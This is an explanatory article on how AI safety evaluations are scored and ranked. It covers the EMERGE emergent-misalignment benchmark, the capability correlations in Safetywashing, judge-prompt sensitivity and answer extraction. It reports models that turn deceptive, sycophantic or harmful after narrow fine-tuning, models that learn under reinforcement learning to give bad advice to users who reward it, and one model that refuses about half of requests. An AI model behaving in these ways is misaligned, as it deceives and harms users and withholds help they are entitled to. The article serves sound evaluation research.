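Suppose alignment training cuts the harmful-response rate from 5% to 2% on base model A and from 40% to 20% on base model B. Model A ends up much safer, but its rate fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 20 for B. Relative to the starting rates, A improved more, with a 60% reduction compared with 50% for B. A researcher therefore has to choose between absolute and relative change before judging which base model responded better to the training.

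Ranking methods by final rate and ranking them by change from the base model can give different orders only when the base models differ. If two methods start from the same model, they have the same starting rate, so the one with the lower final rate also has the larger change on any of the usual measures.

### Four ways to express one result

Let r₀ be the harmful-response rate before training and r₁ the final rate, measured after training. The raw change is r₁ − r₀, and the relative change is (r₁ − r₀)/r₀. A normalised change divides the raw change by the largest change possible in that direction. When the rate falls, the largest possible change is r₀, because the rate can't go below zero, so the normalised change equals the relative change. When the rate rises, the largest possible change is 1 − r₀.

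| Measure | A | B | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final harmful rate | 2% | 20% | Choosing a trained model to deploy |
| Raw change | −3 points | −20 points | Estimating how many harmful responses training prevents |
| Relative change in harmful responses | −60% | −50% | Finding what share of the failures training removed |
| Relative change in safe responses | +3% | +33% | Finding how much the number of safe responses grew |
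| Share of the room used | 60% | 50% | Comparing progress towards a perfect score |

Relative change depends on which responses the researcher counts. In the same data, A has the larger relative change in harmful responses and B has the larger relative change in safe ones. Dividing the change by the room for improvement gives the same result whichever responses are counted. A's safe-response rate rises from 95% to 98%, which is 3 of the 5 possible points, or 60% again.

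The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two methods when a researcher averages over base models. Suppose method P reduces the failure rate of base model A from 5% to 4% and that of B from 40% to 20%, while method Q reduces A's from 5% to 2% and B's from 40% to 24%. P has the larger average raw reduction, 10.5 points against 9.5, and the lower average final rate, 12% against 13%. These two measures always agree when both methods run on the same base models, since the starting rates cancel. But Q ranks higher on relative change, because it removes 50% of failures on average and P removes only 35%. Relative change counts halving A's failure rate as much as halving B's, even though B's starting rate is eight times higher.

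### Rates near 0% and 100%

Relative change is very noisy when the starting rate is low. On 300 test requests, A goes from 15 harmful responses to 6, and B goes from 120 to 60. If the scorer labels three more responses as harmful after training, A's reduction drops from 60% to 40%, while B's drops from 50% to 47.5%. Relative change is undefined for a model that starts with no harmful responses.

Raw change has a different weakness at low rates, because even perfect training can lower A's rate by only 5 points.

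The normalised measure should be interpreted carefully when the starting rate is high and training makes the model worse. A rise from 98% to 99% uses half the remaining room, while a rise from 5% to 6% uses about 1% of it. The measure also becomes lopsided if a researcher divides falls, as well as rises, by 1 − r₀ instead of dividing falls by r₀. A rise can then never score above 1, but a fall from 98% to 49% scores (0.49 − 0.98)/0.02 = −24.5, and one such value would dominate an average. If nearly every response is harmful or nearly every response is safe, no formula solves the problem, and the researcher needs prompts on which the rate of harmful responses has room to rise and fall.

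### EMERGE and its normalised shift

These choices affect research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for the effect. The paper defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning and appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, so a model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice. The increase must also reflect a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

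The team fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models separately on thirteen datasets. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned. The datasets include insecure code, sycophantic answers, and wrong advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. All 104 runs used LoRA with the same settings, one pass through the data and one seed.

The test has 3,202 items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours:

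- abusive or toxic content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear

Each model wrote ten responses to every prompt. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the behaviour in question, where 100 is fully aligned, and separately for coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for the behaviour and above 50 for coherence. Refusals count as good responses to harmful requests but are excluded for behaviours that need a reference answer, such as hallucination.

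To keep the test outside the training domain, the team removed every item on a subject that the training data covered. They also excluded a behaviour from the average if fewer than 100 items remained or if the dataset trained that behaviour directly. For the three datasets with the broadest coverage, these rules left about half the items and five of the eight behaviours.

For behaviour b and training dataset D, the normalised shift is

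Δ_b(D) = [r_b(M′) − r_b(M)] / [1 − r_b(M)],

where r_b(M) is the misaligned rate of the model before fine-tuning and r_b(M′) is the rate afterwards, on the same items. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means that every scored response shows the behaviour, and a negative value means that the model improved. The formula divides falls by 1 − r_b(M) too, but no starting rate was above about 70%, so extreme negative values could not arise. The team calculates the shift for each judge, takes the mean of the two, and then averages over behaviours and datasets to rank the models.

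The table gives that average for each model, followed by the results for deception alone. The last column is the starting rate plus the raw change. This sum is approximate because the items vary with the training dataset.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Deception before (%) | Raw change (points) | Normalised shift | Deception after (%, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 57.8 | 27.3 | 0.641 | 85 |
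| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 46.0 | 23.7 | 0.446 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 56.4 | 17.8 | 0.408 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 0.587 | 75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 0.583 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 0.334 | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 70.3 | 12.3 | 0.425 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 62.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 63 |

On deception, Gemma-3-12B has the largest raw change, but Ministral has the largest normalised shift because its deception rate had less room to rise. Gemma-4-31B's rank varies even more across measures, with the second-highest deception rate after training, the fifth-largest normalised shift and the seventh-largest raw change. Most of its deception was there before the fine-tuning, so using its final score to measure the effect of training would overstate that effect.

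Normalising matters much less for the overall ranking. Averaging the published raw changes over all eight behaviours ranks the models in the same order as averaging the normalised changes. Most behaviours started at low rates, so dividing by the remaining room to increase changes little.

### Controls and equal treatment

A before-and-after difference could come mostly from fine-tuning in general rather than from the harmful content. EMERGE therefore includes a benign control for each of its thirteen datasets. Twelve of the controls use the same prompts with good responses. The control for insecure code uses secure code, but with different prompts.

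The average shift was 0.233 after training on the harmful datasets and −0.023 after training on the controls. On deception, training on the controls improved the models, with a shift of −0.114, compared with +0.429 for the harmful data. The effect of the harmful responses on deception is therefore larger when measured against the controls (0.543) than against the untrained models (0.429). Ministral shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090, so part of its shift after training on insecure code may come from training on code of any kind.

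The same training settings may also have affected the models unequally. Qwen3.8-27B's scores barely changed on any behaviour. It has ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may therefore have had less effect on it. If so, it ranks first more because this form of fine-tuning had little effect on it than because it resists misalignment. At the other end of the ranking, Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general capability, which may account for some of its apparent misalignment.

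### Equal overall rates and different behaviour

Research on emergent misalignment usually reports a single rate, the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues wrote. Domingues and colleagues ran these questions on all 104 fine-tuned models and found 1,317 pairs with identical rates. For the behaviour on which each pair differed most, the median difference was 0.28 in normalised shift, compared with 0.07 when they resampled the items for the same model. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

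The datasets show the same pattern. The insecure code and misaligned mathematics datasets both produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and mathematics raised deception by 0.31. Someone relying on the average rate alone would conclude that neither dataset had an effect.

The single rate is still a fair guide to how much a model changed overall. Its Spearman correlation with the average shift was 0.84 across the 104 models. The eight behaviours also tend to rise together, and one weighted combination of them (the first principal component) accounts for 77.5% of the variation after removing differences between datasets. Deception and CBRN follow this common pattern least. Part of the disagreement may arise simply because the single rate is a final score, and the team never asked the models the eight questions before fine-tuning.

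### How stable the EMERGE ranking is

Each of the thirteen datasets gives a ranking of the eight models. The average ρ between two of these rankings is 0.80, and the lowest, between mathematics and medical advice, is 0.33. Dropping any one dataset from the average gives a ranking that correlates with the full one at ρ = 0.905 or higher. Reversing the order of three adjacent models out of eight would give 0.905. Dropping one dataset in thirteen is a mild test, however, and the average ρ of 0.80 is a better guide for a developer who plans to fine-tune on a single dataset.

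The thresholds had little influence on the ranking. The team tried three cut-offs for coherence and five for misalignment. The lowest ρ with the default ranking was 0.976, which corresponds to one swap between adjacent models. All swaps involved the four models with average shifts between 0.197 and 0.236. The two judges ranked the eight models identically.

The largest gap in the evidence is that each combination of model and dataset was trained with only one seed, so nobody knows how much a second training run would change the scores. The differences among the four middle models are small enough for this to matter. The published 95% intervals, which overlap only for the two Gemma-3 models, come from resampling the test items and so leave out variation between training runs. The intervals for single behaviours also need checking, because six of the eight for hallucination do not contain the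 published estimate. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has an estimate of 0.406 and an interval from 0.435 to 0.463.

### Correlation with general capability

Starting models also differ in general capability, which can affect a safety score directly. A model that reads questions more accurately will give fewer false or confused answers, even without safety training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores followed capability across models. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

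They start with a table of each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescale every benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1 and find the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on this component, which explained 70.8% of the variance for the 26 instruction-tuned models. Finally, they calculate Spearman's ρ between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher is better.

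| Benchmark | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8 |
| Winogender | 75.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3 |
| Sycophancy | −66.8 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated correlations below 40% as low. On these figures, TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability benchmark would.

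The two halves of BBQ show how much a benchmark's details matter. BBQ asks about people in situations where a stereotype suggests an answer. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give the answer, and the correct response is to say so. The disambiguated questions are close to a reading test because the text contains the answer. The BBQ paper includes them for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, reported them as safety results. Winogender, another test of bias, has a similarly high correlation, and the Winogender paper warns that a good score doesn't prove an absence of bias.

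A benchmark may measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Greater capability may cause safer behaviour, for instance by helping a model recognise a harmful request behind indirect wording. Developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if neither capability nor safety caused the other. Ren and colleagues accept that the two are intertwined, noting that greater capability reduces accidents but makes deliberate misuse more dangerous. They argue that if scores rise whenever models get larger, a rise isn't evidence that safety research achieved more than ordinary development would have. A low correlation doesn't establish that a benchmark is good, either.

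Holding the base model fixed addresses much of this concern. The paper gives the example of the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so ranking models by it mostly ranks them by accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the same score may isolate calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, when researchers compare techniques on a single model. A benchmark that is a poor way to rank released models can therefore still be a reasonable way to test an alignment method.

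EMERGE applies a more recent version of the check by correlating changes in misalignment with changes in capability. Across the fine-tuned models, the correlations were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. Loss of capability therefore seems to explain little of the new misbehaviour. But six of the eight models changed in capability by less than 2 points on average, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities hardly varies.

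### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to make the starting points more alike before ranking the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning, to correct for unequal exposure to training data that resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues called this train-before-test and used it in their comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, described earlier.

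For every benchmark, they fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the training data) at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. This produced 1,464 selected models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, which might have been expected to agree from the start, had a τ of only 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after.

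The procedure needs training data for each benchmark, which many safety tests lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which does not need this data. This change also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together.

Zhang and colleagues still consider direct evaluation useful for judging models as released rather than after further training. In safety evaluation, giving every model the same refusal training first would produce a ranking that suits a developer choosing a base model to align, but it would hide the differences in existing safeguards that a buyer cares about. EMERGE resembles this design with harmful training instead, since it trains every model on the same bad data and ranks the models by how much the data damages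 them.

Preparing models equally might also bring back the problem of capability. After equal preparation, a single component explained 86% of the variance in scores across all models and benchmarks, and 93% within one model family. If safety scores behave the same way, a ranking after equal safety training would mostly repeat the capability ranking. None of these benchmarks measured safety, so testing this would take a separate experiment.

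### Correlations depend on which models are in the sample

The correlation between a benchmark and capability can change with the models sampled. In *Safetywashing*, MT-Bench's correlation with capability was 78.7% among instruction-tuned models and 64.2% among pretrained ones. For TruthfulQA, the correlations were 81.2% and 69.7%, respectively. Correlations from smaller samples can be much less stable.

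*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train eleven of the instruction-tuned models from *Safetywashing*, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users rewarded bad advice that they wanted to hear. The model acted as a therapy chatbot in Therapy Talk, as a general assistant answering people who were considering a harmful habit in Action Advice, and discussed politics in Political QA. The study measured how much more harmful or sycophantic the responses became towards the users who rewarded such behaviour than towards the others. It took the largest gap during training and averaged over three seeds.

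The table gives Spearman's ρ between that gap and three properties of the models before training. A positive value means that models with more of the property exploited users more.

| Property | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Capability score | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Score on a sycophancy benchmark (higher is safer) | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

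Larger models were safer in Therapy Talk and more harmful in the other two settings. When the researchers gave the Action Advice chatbot the role of a therapist, the positive correlation between size and harm disappeared. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk result only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users.

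Eshuijs and colleagues say their results extend the *Safetywashing* critique, because most of the seven safety benchmarks they tried did not predict which models would go wrong. They name sycophancy as the only exception. Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions, also gave two significant correlations, but in opposite directions. Across 21 combinations of benchmark and setting, about one correlation would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

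The team left out each model in turn to test how much the correlations depended on single models. In Action Advice, the correlation with the sycophancy benchmark stayed between −0.94 and −0.86, so no single model was responsible for it. In Political QA, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.44, and the team concluded that removing one model can eliminate or even reverse it.

However, the Political QA figures can't all be right. When there are no ties, Spearman's ρ for the full sample is almost exactly the average of the values obtained by leaving out one model at a time, so a full-sample value of −0.57 is impossible if all eleven of those values are −0.03 or higher. The ranges for size and capability in the same setting have the same problem, so these correlations need recalculating before anyone relies on them.

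When few models are compared, a single model can reverse the sign of the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ). In an invented example, five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability and 5, 2, 3, 1 and 4 in safety, which gives ρ = −0.3. Without the most capable model, ρ is +0.4. With eleven models, removing one that ranks first on one list and last on the other has less effect. It would change a ρ of −0.25 to 0, but a ρ of −0.57 only to −0.43.

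Leaving out one model at a time can also miss the influence of a whole family. Five of the eleven models were versions of Qwen1.5, and a pattern specific to that family would remain after removing any one of them. Leaving out one family at a time is a stricter check, but it leaves little data with so few models.

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated Therapy Talk with two pretrained models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest instruction-tuned models did, while instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters did so little or not at all. The larger instruction-tuned models therefore seem to be safer because of their safety training rather than their size alone, and a sample with more pretrained models would probably show a weaker link between size and safety.

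## Fixing the judge, the scoring rule and the comparison model

A measured harmful-response rate depends on the scorer as well as the model, so two models are only comparable if the evaluator scores both in the same way. A scorer has more parts than a results table usually lists:

- the judge model and the wording of its prompt
- the threshold, if the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no
- the rule for extracting an answer from a longer response
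- the treatment of refusals and of outputs that the scorer can't read
- the opponent, in tests where the judge picks the better of two responses

The judge, the scoring rule and the comparison model can each change the ranking. Suppose a judge rates the safety of responses from 0 to 100, and responses below a cut-off count as harmful. Model A has 10% of its responses below 20 and none between 20 and 40, while model B has 5% below 20 and another 10% between 20 and 40. B is safer with a cut-off of 20 (5% harmful against 10%), but A is safer with a cut-off of 40 (10% against 15%). The effect may be small in practice, as in EMERGE, whose ranking barely changed with the thresholds.

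### When an inaccurate judge still ranks correctly

Let r be a model's true share of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge reports

measured rate = s·r + f·(1 − r) = f + (s − f)·r.

If s and f are the same for every model, and s is larger than f, the measured rate rises with the true rate, so the ranking is correct even if every measured rate is wrong. For example, with s = 90% and f = 5%, true rates of 8% and 10% are measured as 11.8% and 13.5%.

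The order can reverse when the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose the judge still catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 6% of the safer model's harmless responses and only 2% of the other's. The measured rate of harmful responses is then 12.7% for the safer model and 10.8% for the other. This could happen if the safer model writes in a style that the judge is more likely to flag by mistake.

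### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the judge's prompt matters. (This is not the Zhang who led the train-before-test study.) Six instruction-tuned models each responded once to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark that covers seven categories of harm, including chemical weapons and copyright. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every response with each of 12 prompts.

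All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether the judge had to assess the response claim by claim or give a single overall verdict, and in whether it had the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. The table gives each model's lowest and highest harmful-response rate. Position 1 is the safest.

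| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Position, ties aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 3 or 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 4 or 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 6 |

DeepSeek comes last under all 12 prompts, although its rate nearly triples between the most lenient and the strictest. Six prompts give exactly the order in the table, and three more give it with one tie. The other three each swap one pair of adjacent models. Two put GLM-5 ahead of Sonnet, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and one puts Sonnet ahead of Kimi by 0.6 points. Kendall's τ between the rankings from any two prompts averages 0.89.

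Comparing models therefore requires scoring them with the same prompt. If one laboratory scored DeepSeek with the most lenient prompt and another scored Sonnet with the strictest, DeepSeek would score 13.3% and Sonnet 21.9%. DeepSeek would look safer, although it is less safe than Sonnet under every prompt used to score both.

A stricter prompt raises some models' rates more than others', so the size of a gap between two models is less informative than which one has the higher rate. GPT-4.1 and Kimi are 0.7 points apart under one prompt (3.2% and 3.9%) and 12.3 points apart under another (5.2% and 17.5%).

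Small changes of wording had the largest effect. The claim-by-claim and overall formats differed by about 3 points on average, and the prompts with and without an expert role by 1.5. Among the three versions of the same combination of format and role, a model's rate varied by up to 10.8 points on average. DeepSeek scored 20.3% with the version that began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with one that began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

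Most of the movement comes from the 100 copyright requests, where the rate across all models varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the overall average moved. The lack of variation on harassment is only weak evidence that the judge is consistent, because it found no harmful responses in that category with any prompt.

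Zhang also resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts disagreed about the order of a pair. Four pairs exceeded 50%: GLM-5 and Sonnet (83.6%), Kimi and Sonnet (67.9%), GPT-4.1 and Kimi (55.8%), and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax (51.5%). A summary elsewhere in the paper includes only three, perhaps because Zhang labels the last pair borderline. These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a single dissenting prompt out of 12 counts as disagreement. Each of the last two pairs ties under one prompt, and resampling breaks such a tie against the usual order about half the time.

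The study has no human labels, so nobody knows whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek. A ranking that holds under all 12 prompts could still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake about one model every time. Sonnet judged its own responses as well as its competitors', so this is a real possibility.

### Changing or combining judge models

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges, and the average τ fell to 0.74. GLM-5 had the highest average harmful-response rate, at 14.2%, against 8.6% for MiniMax and 7.9% for Sonnet, but it had judged the third version of every prompt, which also produced the highest rates with Sonnet as judge. Sonnet is the strictest of the three when they are compared on the same prompts. In the first experiment, it averaged 17.0% on the four prompts later given to GLM-5 and 11.6% on those given to MiniMax. Rankings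 agree less when judge and prompt both change, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on the same responses. The benchmark tests 12 models, all of which accept images and text, on safety risks in Korea. One part, KSAFE-MM-G, adapts general risks to Korean, and the other, KSAFE-MM-C, covers risks specific to Korean society. Two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, classified each response, and the study compared four ways to use the judges' verdicts. The last two columns give τ with the ranking from the main rule, which counts a response as harmful if either judge flags it.

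| Rule | Average rate, G (%) | Average rate, C (%) | τ, G | τ, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge (main rule) | 37.9 | 30.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano only | 33.1 | 21.4 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B only | 24.0 | 23.3 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Both judges | 19.2 | 13.8 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The two judges often disagreed. On KSAFE-MM-C, they agreed on only 45% of the responses that at least one of them flagged. Even so, the safest and least safe models were the same under all four rules.

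The choice of rule affects the order of the models as well as the level of the rates, although Kim and colleagues conclude that it affects only the level. A τ of 0.52 among 12 models means that 16 of the 66 pairs switch order, so someone choosing between two models in the middle of the list could get a different answer from each rule. The comparison is also a weak test, since every alternative rule shares at least one judge with the main rule. A τ between the rankings from GPT-5 nano alone and Qwen3-235B alone would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

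Three of the tested models belong to the same family as one of the judges. When the team scored each of them with only the unrelated judge, none moved by more than two places in the ranking. This is some reassurance that judges don't strongly favour models from their own family, though two places out of 12 could still matter to a buyer.

### Extracting an answer from the response

A scorer has to find the model's answer before marking it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited this step and others in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using ten models. These benchmarks test capability, but multiple-choice safety tests use the same procedures.

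On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the evaluator used pattern matching to find the answer in its generated text, and 86.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Qwen3.6's score fell from 85.9% to 59.2% with the same change, so its 40-point lead over Gemma-4 became a 27-point deficit. These two models are extreme cases. The median difference between the two methods was 2.8 points among the eight affected models.

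Sometimes a score barely reflects the model's ability. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when its output only had to begin with the answer. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the evaluation script limited output to five tokens, while the service hosting the model required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

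Berriche and colleagues then reran all the models under one standard procedure. Nine of the ten moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Spearman's ρ between the original and standardised rankings ranged from 0.73 down to −0.47, with the lowest value on a benchmark of only 100 questions. These rankings changed much more than Zhang's did, probably because a strict extraction rule fails badly on a few models and works well on the rest, so the errors in the formula above differ between models. The team acknowledges that several choices in its own procedure have defensible alternatives, so its ranking isn't definitive either.

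### Unreadable outputs and refusals

In one task from the audit, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule excludes unreadable answers, which gives a score of 100.0%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure was a useful estimate, because Gemma-4 scored 70.9% under the standard procedure.

How to count an unreadable output is less obvious when the request is harmful. Suppose model A gives 12 harmful responses to 300 requests and no unreadable ones, while model B gives 9 harmful responses and 90 unreadable ones.

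| Treatment of unreadable outputs | A (%) | B (%) | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 4.0 | 4.3 | A |
| Count as safe | 4.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Count as harmful | 4.0 | 33.0 | A |

Counting unreadable outputs as safe rewards a model for breaking down. The evaluator should report the number of unreadable outputs for each model and, if there are many, fix the cause instead of choosing a rule for scoring them. The judge's verdicts can also be unreadable. Zhang excluded the 4.6% that were, then recalculated the results with those verdicts counted as safe or as harmful. However, GLM-5's range in that check is 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 in the main results. The check's figures closely match the summary of the three-judge experiment, so Zhang may have run the check on the wrong data.

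Refusing a harmful request is a good response, but a model can also achieve a low harmful-response rate by refusing nearly everything. On KSAFE-MM-C, HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest harmful-response rate, 10.4%, and refused 51.0% of requests. A.X-4.0-VL-Light refused 2.0% and had a harmful-response rate of 43.0%.

Excluding refusals would measure how often a model's answers are harmful. If no response counted as both harmful and a refusal, the published rates imply that Qwen3-VL-30B would fall from fourth safest to eighth, and eight of the 66 model pairs would reverse order. HyperCLOVA would stay first, but with a harmful rate of 21.2%. Both versions are legitimate. Including refusals estimates how much harmful output a model produces, while excluding them estimates how careful its answers are.

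### Judges that prefer style

Many comparisons of alignment methods use judges that choose the better of two responses without checking either against a correct answer. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether these preferences follow factual accuracy and safety. Using Arena-Hard and mostly models based on Llama-3-8B, they told the judge to compare the responses on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score, 0.881 with correctness and 0.727 with safety.

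They also edited one model's responses and measured how much its score fell. Making the tone sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and shortening the responses lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact in each response false lowered it by only 13%.

The experiments have weaknesses. The edits weren't equally large, because sarcasm affects every sentence of a response, while one false statement may be hard to find in a long one. GPT-4o-mini, a small model chosen for its cost, judged the edited responses. Most models also had nearly the same safety score, so the overall verdict could hardly vary with safety.

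A more direct check is whether alignment methods rank in the same order under the judge and on fixed-answer tests. Feuer and colleagues applied five methods, including R-DPO (a version of DPO that penalises length), to one fine-tuned model and compared the Arena-Hard score with average accuracy on sets of knowledge and safety tests with known answers.

| Method | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Safety |
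|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 47.4 |
| No preference training | 4.4 | 23.2 | 47.9 |

The judge ranks the five methods in almost the reverse order of their knowledge scores, with nine of ten pairs reversed (τ = −0.8). Several of the knowledge scores are nearly equal, but ORPO is clearly ahead of IPO and DPO. For safety, the judge and the tests agree on six pairs and disagree on three, with one tie. The safety order is less certain because the paper gives DPO's score as 46.8 in one place and 48.5 in another. All five methods greatly improved the Arena-Hard score, but only IPO improved safety, by 0.6 points.

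The abstract states that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. But in the paper's own comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have fixed answers. With only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

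Later work found that style also affects judges that look only for harm. According to Zhang's summary, Eiras and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in response style could raise a judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, by up to 0.24. Models differ in style, so such errors could change their ranking as well as their measured rates of harmful responses.

### One fixed opponent

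AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with the same fixed opponent, so ten models need ten sets of comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare them all with each other. Ranking by win rate assumes that a model that wins more often against this opponent is also better in general.

That assumption can fail even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a test of models A, B and C has equal numbers of three types of request. The judge ranks the models A > B > C on factual questions, B > C > A on requests for advice, and C > A > B on harmful requests. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three types. This cycle makes the preferences non-transitive. The table gives the win rates, counting a model as winning 50% of comparisons with itself.

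| Fixed opponent | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 33 | 67 | C, A, B |
| B | 67 | 50 | 33 | A, B, C |
| C | 33 | 67 | 50 | B, C, A |

Each model comes first against one of the opponents, and all three orders are correct descriptions of who beats whom.

Feuer and colleagues examined the choice of opponent by changing parts of Arena-Hard one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The opponent and the judge's instructions affected the results most. Judging each pair in both orders made little difference, as did asking the judge to write its own answer first. Even replacing the questions with ones from popular internet forums barely changed the ranking.

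Differences between models are also harder to detect when the opponent is much weaker or stronger than they are. Suppose two models win 50% and 60% of comparisons with an evenly matched opponent. With 500 requests, that gap is about 3.2 standard errors. Against an opponent so weak that the first model wins 98%, the second would win about 98.7% if its odds of winning are still one and a half times the first model's. The gap is then only 0.8 standard errors, and the two models could easily swap places by chance. Arena-Hard's original opponent was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which is now too weak to separate leading models well. Win rates against a new opponent can't be compared with the old ones, so the evaluator has to run the older models again.

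### Checks on the scorer

Evaluators who store every response can change the judge or the extraction rule without running the tested models again, so adding a second judge takes fairly little work. The second judge should come from a developer with no model in the test, and it should score the same responses with the same prompt. Evaluators should then report the τ between the two judges' separate rankings and list the pairs of models that the judges order differently. In a pairwise test, they should also compare the rankings produced with a second opponent, although this requires new comparisons.

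Testing other wordings of the judge's prompt costs about as much. The evaluator should write two or three alternatives before seeing any results, to avoid choosing a favourable one, and report each model's range across them. Three versions would have revealed the problem in Zhang's data. Among the three prompts that asked for an overall verdict without an expert role, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 20.3% to 37.5%, and the models' order stayed the same apart from one tie.

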